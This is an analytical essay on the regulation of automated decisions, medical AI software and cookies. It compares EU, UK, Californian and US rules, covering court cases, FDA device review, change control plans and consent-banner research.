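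After a German lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, for information about her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. On 7 December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The court relied on evidence that lenders almost always refused applicants with low scores.

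The judgment applies Article 22 at an earlier step, where usually no human is involved. But it doesn't cover every score. A lender that treats the score as one of several serious considerations may not be drawing on it strongly. The court set no percentage, so agencies may need to know how customers use the scores to tell whether Article 22 applies.

The court also confirmed that Article 22 prohibits these decisions unless an exception applies. A company that makes one without an exception therefore breaks the law even if the person affected never complains.

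### Dun & Bradstreet and the content of an explanation

A second case concerned what a company must explain. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The GDPR entitles people affected by automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". She asked for this information, but Dun & Bradstreet did not give her enough.

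On 27 February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually used to turn a person's data into the result. A complicated formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step if the person can't understand it. The court suggested that a company might show how different personal data would have changed the outcome. For the earlier applicant with an 18% risk of default, the company would tell her that either fewer late payments or a longer time in her job would have been enough.

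The company had relied on trade secrecy. The court held that a country can't automatically rule out an explanation on the grounds that it might reveal a trade secret. In a dispute, the company must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the person's rights against the company's interests. In 2014, Germany's highest civil court had ruled under the old directive that SCHUFA did not have to reveal its scoring formula.

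The European explanation can therefore be more useful than an American list of reasons, but it covers fewer refusals, and the applicant usually has to ask for it. These two judgments came about 28 and 30 years after the EU first adopted the right. The meaning of basic terms such as "decision" was uncertain for most of the time Article 15 was in force and for five years under Article 22.

### What the cases add up to

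Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna (2022), in *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR*, counted 19 court rulings and more than 50 enforcement decisions, opinions or pieces of guidance from regulators. They came from 18 countries in the European Economic Area, as well as Britain and the EU's data-protection supervisor. That isn't many in four years for a right that applies across the economy, but the review could include only public cases.

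The review also found that courts and regulators often protected people through the GDPR's general, technology-neutral rules, such as those on fairness and transparency, when Article 22 did not apply. Counting only successful claims under Article 22 would therefore understate how much protection people had against automated decisions.

Regulators have fined companies in cases like the loan example. In 2023 Berlin's data-protection authority fined a bank €300,000 after it automatically refused a credit card to a customer with a good credit score and high income, and gave only general information about its procedure. In 2025 Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to explain automated refusals properly. Both fines were for failures to explain, so we can't tell from them how many refusals were wrong.

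### Britain's replacement for Article 22

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions that took effect on 5 February 2026. Companies may now make most solely automated decisions without relying on a contract, consent or a specific law, although they still need a lawful reason to use the data. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data.

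The Act keeps the main safeguards. A company must tell people about a significant automated decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for human intervention. For someone refused a loan, these rights are close to those Article 22 gave under its contract exception. The larger change is for the lender, which no longer has to prove that automation was necessary.

Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. This puts the regulators' old warning about nominal review into law, but people can still dispute what "meaningful" means. Ministers can settle some of these disputes without a new Act by making regulations about what does or doesn't count.

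### California's test for a human reviewer

California's privacy regulator issued rules on automated decision-making technology that took effect on 1 January 2026, but companies already using the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply to significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Companies must give notice before using the technology, explain on request how it works and, with some exceptions, let people opt out.

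The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. A review counts as human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the result, examines it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. A reviewer could meet these formal conditions and still agree with the computer every time. An inspector can check training records and permissions more easily than the quality of the reviewer's judgement.

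An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially helped a person decide. The regulator dropped that provision after businesses objected, so a company can still avoid these duties by using a qualified reviewer. The rules name lending, but many ordinary loans fall outside them because California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the federal financial privacy law.

### The EU's proposed change

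In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend Article 22 as part of the digital omnibus, in a separate bill from the one that delayed parts of the AI Act. The proposal would rewrite the article as a list of conditions under which companies may automate significant decisions. Under the proposed text, as printed in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if it "could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". For example, a bank's automated decision would no longer fail this test just because an employee could have made it.

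Several governments in the Council wanted to keep the existing structure. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital-rights group EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of the Commission's rewrite. An April note from the Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition with limited exceptions but adds to the preamble that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if automation is not the only way to make it. The Council's June draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), includes the same point.

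In the April note, the Council also recorded that several governments objected to a separate article on using personal data to develop AI, because they thought it would contradict the "technology neutral nature of the GDPR". They did not apply that reasoning to Article 22, which has depended on automation from the start. By June the drafters had moved the point about AI development into the preamble, where it can guide interpretation without becoming a separate rule.

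Turki describes a study by the European Trade Union Institute that applied the Commission's proposals to four past workplace cases, including those against Uber. According to the study, Uber would have been in a stronger position because it could have argued that automated fraud checks were necessary even though people could do them. That seems right about the contract exception, but the Commission would replace only the first two paragraphs of Article 22, so the drivers would keep their rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. The change also wouldn't make a nominal review meaningful.

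The proposal's limits on access to personal data might matter more to the drivers. The Commission wanted companies to be able to refuse requests made for purposes other than data protection, which could include preparing an employment claim. The governments' drafts focus instead on requests made with abusive intent, which the company would have to demonstrate. Without the company's records, a worker may be unable to prove that nobody reviewed the case properly.

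The governments announced their agreed position on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations can start once the European Parliament has its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Parliament was still discussing the proposal in mid-November, so the existing Article 22 remains in force.

| | What brings a decision under the rule | Status in late 2026 |
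|---|---|---|
| **EU, Article 22** | Solely automated decision with a significant effect | In force, amendment under discussion |
| **Britain, 2025 Act** | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | In force since February 2026 |
| **California** | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | In force, compliance deadline for existing uses is 1 January 2027 |

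Another EU law, a consumer credit directive adopted in 2023, lets people ask for an explanation and a human review if a lender's assessment of them "involves" automated processing of personal data. Member states had to apply the directive from 20 November 2026. The assessment doesn't have to be "solely" automated, so borrowers keep these rights even if an employee approves the computer's result. The directive is still technology-specific, but its requirements are much harder to avoid.

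### Judging the two designs

The American duty to give reasons covers more lending decisions than Article 22 does. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people. Software alone refuses 6,000, employees approve the software's recommendation to refuse 3,000, and loan officers refuse 1,000 using their own judgement. All 10,000 can get reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Article 22 clearly covers 6,000 of the refusals and might cover up to 3,000 more, depending on what the employees did. But Article 22 also covers workers, tenants and others whom an American credit law doesn't help.

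Neither technology-neutral nor AI-specific rules on explanation and review obviously cover harmless decisions. A person wrongly denied a loan needs an explanation as much when a loan officer made the mistake as when a computer did, which weakens the case for limiting the right to reasons to automated decisions. The case for limiting the right to human review in this way is stronger, because someone whose case a person has already considered properly gains less from another human review.

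The American duty has also been more durable. Its trigger has stayed the same since the 1970s, whether the decision came from a loan officer, a scorecard or a neural network. The European right has survived in some form for almost as long, but legislators have rewritten its conditions several times, and Britain has removed most of the ban. The right probably survived its early years partly because it was rarely used, and courts had little occasion to decide what Article 15 meant.

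There is little evidence on compliance in either the United States or Europe. An American examiner can easily see whether a lender sent a notice, but needs access to the model to check whether the stated reasons were the real ones. European regulators face the same difficulty. Article 22 of the GDPR is harder still to enforce because it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so regulators must also investigate how any human reviewer worked before they examine the explanation.

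It is even less clear which design prevents more unfair refusals. The Berlin and Hamburg cases show that customers sometimes get an explanation only after a regulator steps in, but there is no count of mistakes corrected under either law. Even with those counts, we couldn't tell whether better results in one place came from which decisions the law covers or which rights it gives, because the laws differ in both. Americans get reasons after every refusal but no general right to human review, while Europeans get broader rights after fewer decisions.

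The Commission estimates that its wider digital package could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but that figure doesn't isolate Article 22. The cost of human review depends mainly on when it happens. If an employee spends one minute approving each of 10,000 refusals, the lender pays for about 167 hours of work that may catch very little. If instead 3% of those applicants ask for a 20-minute review, the lender pays for 100 hours. Careful review on request would cost less than brief review of every refusal if fewer than about 5% of those applicants asked for it.

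## Approval of medical software and of later changes to it

Rights to an explanation help people after an automated decision about them. In medicine that is often too late, because some harms, such as a radiation overdose, are irreversible. Medical regulators therefore check many products before companies may sell them, under laws that mostly do not depend on how a product works.

### How device law came to cover software

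The US Congress gave the FDA broad powers over medical devices in 1976. The law covers machines, instruments and similar articles "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease" or in its treatment or prevention. A product's intended use is the purpose its maker offers it for. A program that does simple arithmetic is therefore a device if its maker sells it to calculate insulin doses, but not if its maker sells it to add up invoices.

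The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, as *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* explains. Many in the lowest class need no review before sale. The riskiest, such as pacemakers, generally need premarket approval, for which the maker must show that the device is safe and effective. Most of the others go through the 510(k) route, where the maker only has to show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market.

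Few medical devices contained software in 1976. In *The FDA and Software A Historical Overview with Dr. Donna Bea Tillman*, Tillman recalls that software appeared in pacemakers, imaging systems and heart monitors over the next 10 to 15 years. The law covered this software without amendment, but did not guarantee that anyone examined it closely.

The Therac-25, a Canadian radiation therapy machine, is the best-known example. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. At least three of the patients died from their injuries. The machine could treat a patient with a weak beam of electrons, or fire a much stronger beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. Earlier models had physical safeguards against firing the strong beam with the target out of place. The manufacturer left these safeguards out of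 the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

At a hospital in Texas, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within eight seconds. The software registered only part of the correction, and the patient received roughly 100 times the intended dose. An earlier model had the same software error, but its physical safeguards had kept the error from hurting anyone.

The Therac-25 had reached the American market through a comparison with those earlier models. The comparison left out the most important difference, which was that software now did the job of the safeguards. The law's scope was adequate, but its review procedure didn't require anyone to test the software.

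The FDA responded partly with guidance on software and partly with general rules. In 1991 it wrote instructions for staff who reviewed computer-controlled devices, and in 1996 it published a draft to replace them, announced in FDA's *Guidance for the Content of Premarket Submissions for Medical Devices Containing Software* (1996). A study of recalls between 1983 and 1991, cited in Mintz's *Coverage of FDA’s AI/ML Medical Devices Workshop* (2021), attributed over 90% of software failures to design errors, generally because makers had not validated the software before routine production. In 1996 the FDA began to require formal design checks for all devices in the two higher classes, whether or not they contained software. In the lowest class it required these checks for only a few types, including any device "automated with computer software".

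In the late 1980s, the FDA drafted a general policy on software that would have exempted some programs from review if a competent person could step in before the output affected a patient, but it never finished the policy. According to Scrip's *US FDA readies to put fingerprints on mobile medical apps*, regulators decided that an overarching policy was impractical because the technology was growing more complex so quickly. The FDA withdrew the draft in 2005 and deleted it from its website. According to Fish & Richardson's *New FDA Draft Guidance Sheds Light On Regulation of 'Mobile Medical Apps'*, this left companies "somewhat in the dark" about when software counted as a device. The technology-neutral law of 1976 outlasted the software policy, but companies had wanted the detail that the policy was supposed to provide.

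### An image reader on the 510(k) route

Suppose a company has trained a neural network to spot collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The company and its figures are invented, but the steps follow the 510(k) route.

The company first states the software's intended use, which is to flag suspicious X-rays so that a radiologist reads them sooner. If the company claimed that the software could diagnose a collapsed lung without a radiologist, it would need a different comparison and probably much stronger evidence.

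Next, the manufacturer picks an earlier device with the same intended use, known as a predicate. The predicate might use hand-written rules to look for the edge of the lung. The neural network can still be equivalent if the difference in technology raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the data show that the network is at least as safe and effective. In 2018, the FDA also created a category for software that flags urgent images, with its own testing requirements. The technology-neutral law therefore relies on technology-specific requirements at a lower level.

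The company then tests the software on 500 stored X-rays, 200 of which show a collapsed lung according to a panel of radiologists. The software detects 186 of those 200 (93%) and correctly finds no collapsed lung in 276 of the other 300 (92%). If these results compare well with the predicate's, the FDA clears the device and publishes a summary. It normally aims for 90 days of review. The 510(k) route does not require prospective testing on people (*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025).

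The test does not show how many of the software's flags would be false alarms in a hospital. In the test set, 40% of the X-rays show a collapsed lung, but in a hospital the figure might be 2%. At that rate, out of 10,000 X-rays, the software would correctly flag 186 and wrongly flag 784, so about four in five flags would be false alarms. Radiologists would soon notice and might start to ignore the flags. A trial in a working hospital could show whether patients with collapsed lungs got treated sooner, but the company can sell its product without one.

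The cleared reader can now serve as the predicate for the next company's product. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) warns that gaps in evidence can spread through chains of predicates. Nearly all AI devices use this route, with a share of 94.6% in 2024 according to *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis*. The neutral law has not kept AI out of medicine. The number of authorised AI devices rose from fewer than 100 in 2018 to over 1,247 by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*.

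### Mammography software, old and new

Software that helps radiologists read mammograms has the longest record. In 1998 the FDA approved the first program that marked suspicious spots for a second look. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, soon began to pay extra for the use of such software, and the software spread quickly.

Fenton and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, studied 429,345 mammograms from 43 American centres, seven of which adopted computer-aided detection software between 1998 and 2002. At those seven centres, the share of women without cancer who were correctly given the all-clear fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about 20%. The number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms barely changed, rising from 4.15 to 4.20.

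The centres in that study were new to the software and used film. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman and colleagues, 2015) covered 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, after radiologists had had time to learn the software. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms both with and without it. The 107 radiologists who worked both ways missed more cancers on average when using it. Neither study assigned the software at random, so centres that used it may have differed in other ways, but both studies were large, covered different periods and found no benefit.

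The 1998 program had gone through premarket approval, the strictest route, so the 510(k) route can't be blamed for this. The weakness was in what the evidence measured. A program can mark many cancers that radiologists overlooked and still not help if it also produces so many false marks that they stop taking it seriously. In 2020 the FDA moved this kind of software into the middle risk class, which opened the 510(k) route to newer versions.

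The newer programs, which use machine learning, did much better in at least one large trial. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on about 106,000 women randomly assigned to normal reading or to reading supported by AI. The software scored each image for risk, and usually only the highest-risk images went to two radiologists. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and AI did not increase false alarms. An earlier analysis found that AI reduced the number of readings by 44%.

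Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, since some would never have made the woman ill. A better measure is the number of cancers that appear between screenings, because screening missed them or they grew fast. The AI group had 12% fewer of these, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial gives good evidence that AI can replace much of the second reading without harm, and weaker evidence that it prevents dangerous cancers. The result doesn't apply directly to the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram and there is no second reading to replace.

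Companies did not need any of this evidence to sell the software. The difference between the old programs and the new one became clear because researchers chose to study the programs, in one case 17 years after approval.

### Recalls and missing evidence

Recalls give a rougher picture of how the other AI devices have performed. In the United States, a recall often means that the maker corrects a product, for example with a software update, while hospitals keep using it.

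*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) examined 903 AI devices on the FDA's list. Makers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), half within about 1.2 years of the FDA's decision. The FDA's summaries reported a clinical study for 505 of the 903 devices, but for only 13 of the 43 recalled ones. The recall rate was therefore 2.6% for devices with a reported study and 7.5% for the rest.

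*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps* matched 950 devices to recall records in November 2024 and counted 182 recalls of 60 devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, and errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. Another study used almost the same list of devices but counted 43 recalled devices, so the count depends noticeably on how researchers match product names to recall notices.

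A newer cohort study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), also found that missing information on clinical studies was among the factors most strongly associated with a recall. It identified few devices that makers had formally withdrawn from the market.

Devices with clinical studies may be recalled less often for reasons other than the studies themselves. For example, careful companies may both run more studies and write better software. Publicly traded companies made about half of the 950 devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls, perhaps because hospitals use their products more and therefore find more faults. Recall counts also exclude faults in products that nobody uses and harms that no one traces to the software, such as a tumour that both the program and the radiologist missed.

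It is easier to show that evidence about patients is lacking. Of the 1,357 AI devices in the 2026 count, researchers had tested only three for their effect on patient outcomes. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) reviewed the summaries of 168 devices authorised in 2024. Only 43.5% of the summaries gave the sex of the patients in the test data, and 15.5% gave their race or ethnicity. A hospital whose patients differ from those in the test can't tell from a summary without these details whether the software will work for them.

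These weaknesses don't come from the law's neutrality as such. The 510(k) route requires as little of many devices that contain no software, and Congress could require clinical trials for every device in the middle risk class without mentioning AI. The better argument for an AI-specific requirement is that a neural network's accuracy can drop when the scanner or the patients change, which is less of a danger with a surgical clamp.

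### The decision-support exemption

In 2016, Congress made the law more specific to reduce regulation of medical software. The 21st Century Cures Act excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a device, including some software that supports doctors' decisions, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. Decision-support software must meet four conditions to be excluded. It must not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test or a pattern of signals, such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information, and it must make recommendations to a health professional. The professional must also be able to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation and not have to rely mainly on the software, as quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

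| Software | Excluded from device law? |
|---|---|
| **Flags collapsed lungs on X-rays** | No, because it analyses an image |
| **Warns a doctor that two drugs interact and shows the published evidence** | Yes |
| **Gives the same warning to the patient** | No, because the user isn't a health professional |
| **Suggests a treatment to a doctor without showing the reasons** | No, because the doctor can't review the basis |

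The first condition is the most rigid and depends on the type of input. A simple program that measures the width of a bone on an X-ray fails it, while a complicated one that reads a patient's whole written record may pass. The last condition isn't tied to any technique, but it is easier to meet with some than with others, because the maker of a short list of rules can show the doctor every step and the maker of a large neural network usually can't.

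The wording of these conditions has not changed since 2016, but the FDA's interpretation has. In its 2022 guidance, the agency read the exemption narrowly. Software generally lost the exemption if it produced a single answer, such as a risk score, or advised on urgent decisions, because people in a hurry tend to trust a computer without checking. A warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, therefore counted as a device. Cooley's *FDA Latest Twist on Digital Health Oversight Brings Big Shift* (2023) noted that some of these limits were not in the statute. Critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate's health committee, argued that the limits held back useful products.

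On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced that guidance. It said it would not enforce device law against software that gives a doctor a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. Gonzalez and Newberger consider them more than minor in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), and find it unusual that the FDA did not ask for public comment first. The FDA's commissioner presented the change as a way to promote AI, although the guidance doesn't specifically mention AI.

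A day later the FDA also withdrew a 2017 guidance document on the clinical evaluation of medical software, as Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports. A company building a borderline product now has less official guidance on what evidence to collect, and more products can avoid review altogether.

Congress has not amended the exemption in ten years, but reinterpretation shrank the set of products it covers in 2022 and expanded it in 2026. Makers of exempt software don't have to report malfunctions to the FDA as device makers do, so there is no count of the harm this software has done, and nobody can say which of the two interpretations protected patients better.

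### Europe's software rule and the AI Act

European law made its rules for medical software stricter. Under the old directive, makers could place most standalone medical software in the lowest class and certify it themselves. Rule 11 of the 2017 Medical Device Regulation puts software in class IIa or higher if it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The software goes into class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and into class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Most AI tools that support diagnosis fall into class IIa or IIb.

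Rule 11 is technology-specific because it applies only to software, but it doesn't depend on the technique the software uses. A table of simple rules and a neural network fall into the same class if doctors use them for the same decision. The rule's weak point is the word "could". A missed collapsed lung can kill, so the maker of the X-ray reader might have to argue with its assessor about whether a program that only changes the order of a radiologist's work belongs in the top class.

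Any device in class IIa or above needs an assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has authorised to check products. That requirement also makes an AI device high-risk under the AI Act, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains. Rule 11 therefore puts most diagnostic AI in the Act's high-risk group, although legislators wrote the rule years before the Act.

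The maker of the X-ray reader then has to manage risks, keep technical documents and monitor its product under two laws. MedTech Europe, the device industry's trade association, wanted the requirements to be in device law alone. In early 2026 the European Parliament's lead committees took a similar view during the negotiations on the digital omnibus and proposed moving medical devices from Section A of the Act's first annex to Section B. Most of the Act's duties don't apply directly to products in Section B, and the law for each product has to incorporate equivalent duties instead.

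Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected that AI devices would keep the high-risk label but lose "meaningful high-risk obligations". Whether that is right depends on what device law would have required by the time of the move. The objection would have been much weaker if legislators had set a deadline for writing equivalent duties into device law, as they did for machinery.

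The plan failed on 7 May 2026, when negotiators agreed to exempt industrial machinery after pressure from Germany but left medical devices in Section A, as MedTech Europe reported with regret in *AI Act deal lands* (2026). Device makers still got the delay to August 2028, and the amendments the European Union adopted in July give the Commission until August 2027 to specify which overlapping duties it will limit.

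The question is still open, however, because the Commission raised it again in a separate bill in December 2025. The bill would revise device law and also amend the list in the AI Act's annex, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The industry described the revision as an opportunity to continue the discussion (MedTech Europe (2026)). Germany's association of testing organisations warned in September against using the reform to take devices out of the AI Act (*EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026)). Both groups have a financial interest in the outcome, since manufacturers pay testing organisations for assessments.

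RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. According to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026), the Parliament was due to vote in December 2026. The member states' governments must also agree, and until they do, AI devices remain under both laws.

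### Software that changes after approval

American and European device laws are both designed for products that change little after they are assessed. In the United States, the maker of a cleared device needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This works for devices that rarely change, such as an infusion pump that gets a new motor every few years.

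A neural network is different because retraining it on new images adjusts millions of internal values at once, so any patient's result may change. If the maker of the X-ray reader retrained it every month and each review took 90 days, three newer versions would be waiting by the time the FDA cleared the first. The maker would probably stop updating, and the software would get worse as hospitals bought new scanners. If the software instead kept learning by itself, it could drift away from the version the FDA had reviewed.

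The FDA first tried reviewing companies instead of products. *A decade of review in global regulation and research* describes Pre-Cert, a pilot the FDA started in 2017 with nine companies, including Apple, Roche and Verily. The FDA would check whether a company developed and monitored its software well. Companies that passed would get a faster review of their products, or no review for the least risky ones.

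When the pilot ended in September 2022, the FDA concluded that it would need new legislation to put the approach into practice. Existing law required it to judge each device and did not allow it to judge the maker instead. The pilot also covered too few products to show whether good companies reliably make safe software. Knight Capital's faulty review of its own trading controls is a reason to be careful about trusting a firm's procedures instead of testing what it produces.

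The second idea was a predetermined change control plan, which lists changes the manufacturer may later make without a new application. The FDA suggested such plans for AI in a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021. Congress gave them a clear legal basis in December 2022 for devices in general, so a pump manufacturer can use one too. The FDA's main guidance, issued in December 2024 and updated in August 2025, is specific to AI. This division is sensible because the statute won't need amending if manufacturers of other products want such plans, and the guidance can cover retraining in detail.

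### How a change control plan works

*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* sets out the three parts of a plan. The description of modifications lists what the maker may change. The modification protocol explains how the maker will carry out and test each change, and what result counts as a pass. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device.

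For the X-ray reader, the description might allow retraining only on images from new brands of scanner. The protocol might require a test on X-rays from patients whose images the company had not used for training. The company would calculate a 95% confidence interval for the share of collapsed lungs that the retrained version finds, and the version would pass only if the lower end of that interval were at least 88%.

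| Retrained version | Collapsed lungs found | Score | Lower end of the range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 372 of 400 | 93% | 90.1% | Pass |
| **B** | 360 of 400 | 90% | 86.7% | Fail |
| **B, with a larger test** | 1,440 of 1,600 | 90% | 88.4% | Pass |

Version B scores above 88% but fails the first test, because with 400 images the company can't rule out that the true figure is below that. It passes with the same score on 1,600 images, so the limit gives the company a reason to collect more test data. The plan also needs a limit on false alarms, since a version that flagged every X-ray would find all the collapsed lungs.

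The choice of comparison matters as much as the number. If the plan instead let each version find up to two percentage points fewer than the one before, a reader that started at 93% could be down to 83% after five updates, although every update had passed. A fixed limit prevents that, but a version that deserves to fail can still pass by luck. If the chance of that is 5%, a company that tries 20 such versions on separate test sets has a 64% chance that at least one passes. The protocol should therefore also limit the number of attempts or make the company report all of them.

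One plan in use covers Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update made under this plan. The retrained version had to meet the same limits as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom it identifies) and specificity (the share of others whom it clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The maker also checked that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the previous one for subgroups of patients. Because this check compares each version with the previous one, performance for a subgroup could in principle decline slowly over many updates while the software still met the overall limits.

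### How far the plans reach

In the study of FDA summaries, 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had a change control plan, and 15 of those 28 were in radiology. The FDA finished its guidance only in December of that year, so the share may well have risen since. Some makers may also not want a plan, because they would have to decide before the first sale what they will want to change later and prove that they can test those changes.

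A plan covers only changes that the maker can describe in advance. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan isn't blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. The maker of the X-ray reader could add a scanner brand under its plan, but it would need a new submission for the software to look for pneumonia as well or to choose a treatment. In practice a plan fits software that stays fixed between tested updates. A model that updates itself after every patient leaves no time to run the test in the protocol, although *Predetermined Change Control Plans* presents the plans as a way to exploit continuous learning.

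The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn. Changes that the provider specified in advance and that were part of the original assessment don't count as a substantial modification, so they don't require a new assessment. Because the high-risk duties for devices start only in 2028, notified bodies have no experience yet of applying this rule.

There is almost no evidence on whether the plans make patients safer. A fair comparison would measure the accuracy of similar devices with and without plans in hospitals over several years, including devices whose makers stopped updating them. Recall counts can't replace this comparison, because a maker that corrects a fault by retraining under its plan may never need to announce a recall.

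The plans work least well when the maker doesn't control the model. A company might build a tool for doctors on a general-purpose language model that another firm runs and updates. The company can test each new version against its own limits, but only if the supplier announces the change and keeps the old version available during testing. A bank in that position can ask its supplier for evidence and accept some uncertainty. A device maker has to show the FDA a protocol that works, so it may have to insist on a frozen copy of the model or choose a smaller one it can run itself.

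## Consent, disclosure and audit duties tied to a named technology

The FDA reviews a medical device's test results before doctors use it. No regulator could do that for every website that tracks its visitors or every employer that screens applicants with software, so legislators have often required them to follow a procedure when they use the technology. A website must ask before it stores a cookie, and a New York employer must commission an audit before software ranks its applicants. These duties are easy to write into law, but they protect people only if somebody acts on the visitor's answer or the audit's findings.

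### Cookies and Article 5(3)

A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser so the site can recognise the browser later. A shop can use cookies to remember what is in a customer's basket, and an advertising company whose code runs on thousands of sites can use them to record which of those sites a person visits.

Article 5(3) of the EU's 2002 ePrivacy Directive covers cookies without naming them. It applies whenever someone stores information on a user's "terminal equipment", such as a phone or computer, or reads information already there. They must first give the user clear information and get consent, unless the storage serves only to transmit a communication or is strictly necessary for a service the user asked for. The original version only gave users a chance to refuse, and the EU changed this to consent in 2009. In 2019, the EU Court of Justice held that a pre-ticked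 box is not consent, and that the rule applies even if the information isn't personal data.

The rule is technology-specific because it depends on a technical act, but that act is broad. The law firm Freshfields points out that the rule covers smart devices that did not exist when legislators wrote it. In 2024, European data-protection regulators concluded that it can also cover tracking pixels and links containing a personal identifier.

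The rule's coverage still matches the harm poorly. A site may need consent to store a random number on visitors' devices just to count how many return, although it never learns who they are. A shop that records on its own servers everything a logged-in customer looks at learns much more, but the rule doesn't cover that record because keeping it doesn't involve the customer's device. The GDPR does apply to the shop, so the customer has some protection.

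Article 5(3) does not require a consent banner. When the EU introduced the consent requirement, the preamble suggested that people could express consent through their browser settings. But each site was responsible for getting its own consent, and a site that earns money from tracking would rather word the request itself.

### How people respond to banners

Utz, Degeling, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, ran three field experiments on a German website with more than 80,000 visitors. Visitors were more likely to respond to a consent notice at the lower left of the screen than at the top. More of them accepted tracking when given a simple yes-or-no choice than when they had to allow each category or company separately. When the site left every box unticked, fewer than 0.1% agreed to cookies from other companies.

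*Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, by Nouwens, Liccardi, Veale and colleagues (2020), tested eight consent banner designs on 40 people as they browsed. Removing the refusal button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while putting detailed choices on that page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The sample was small, but the results are consistent with the German experiments. The researchers also examined banners on 680 popular British sites and found that only 11.8% met the minimum legal conditions they checked.

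If a button's position can change so many answers, the answers are weak evidence of what people want. According to GDPRLocal's *Cookie Banner Reform Where the EU Digital Omnibus Debate Stands*, the privacy campaign group noyb has put the share of users who actively want tracking at 3% to 10%, compared with consent rates of up to 90%. People who dislike tracking may still accept it to read an article, so manipulation doesn't necessarily explain the whole gap, though the experiments suggest that it explains much of it.

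Refusing cookies doesn't always work. Matte, Bielova and Santos (2020), in *Do Cookie Banners Respect My Choice?*, tested 560 European websites and found at least one suspected violation on 54% of them. On 27 sites, the banner recorded consent after the user had refused.

Banners also take time. Someone who spends five seconds on each of three banners a day loses about an hour and a half a year.

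Rules about design seem to help more than a duty merely to ask for consent. In January 2022 France's data-protection authority announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because refusing cookies took more clicks than accepting them. A few months later, Google added a button to reject all cookies. The regulator had changed what it required under the rule, and that change did not depend on whether the rule named cookies.

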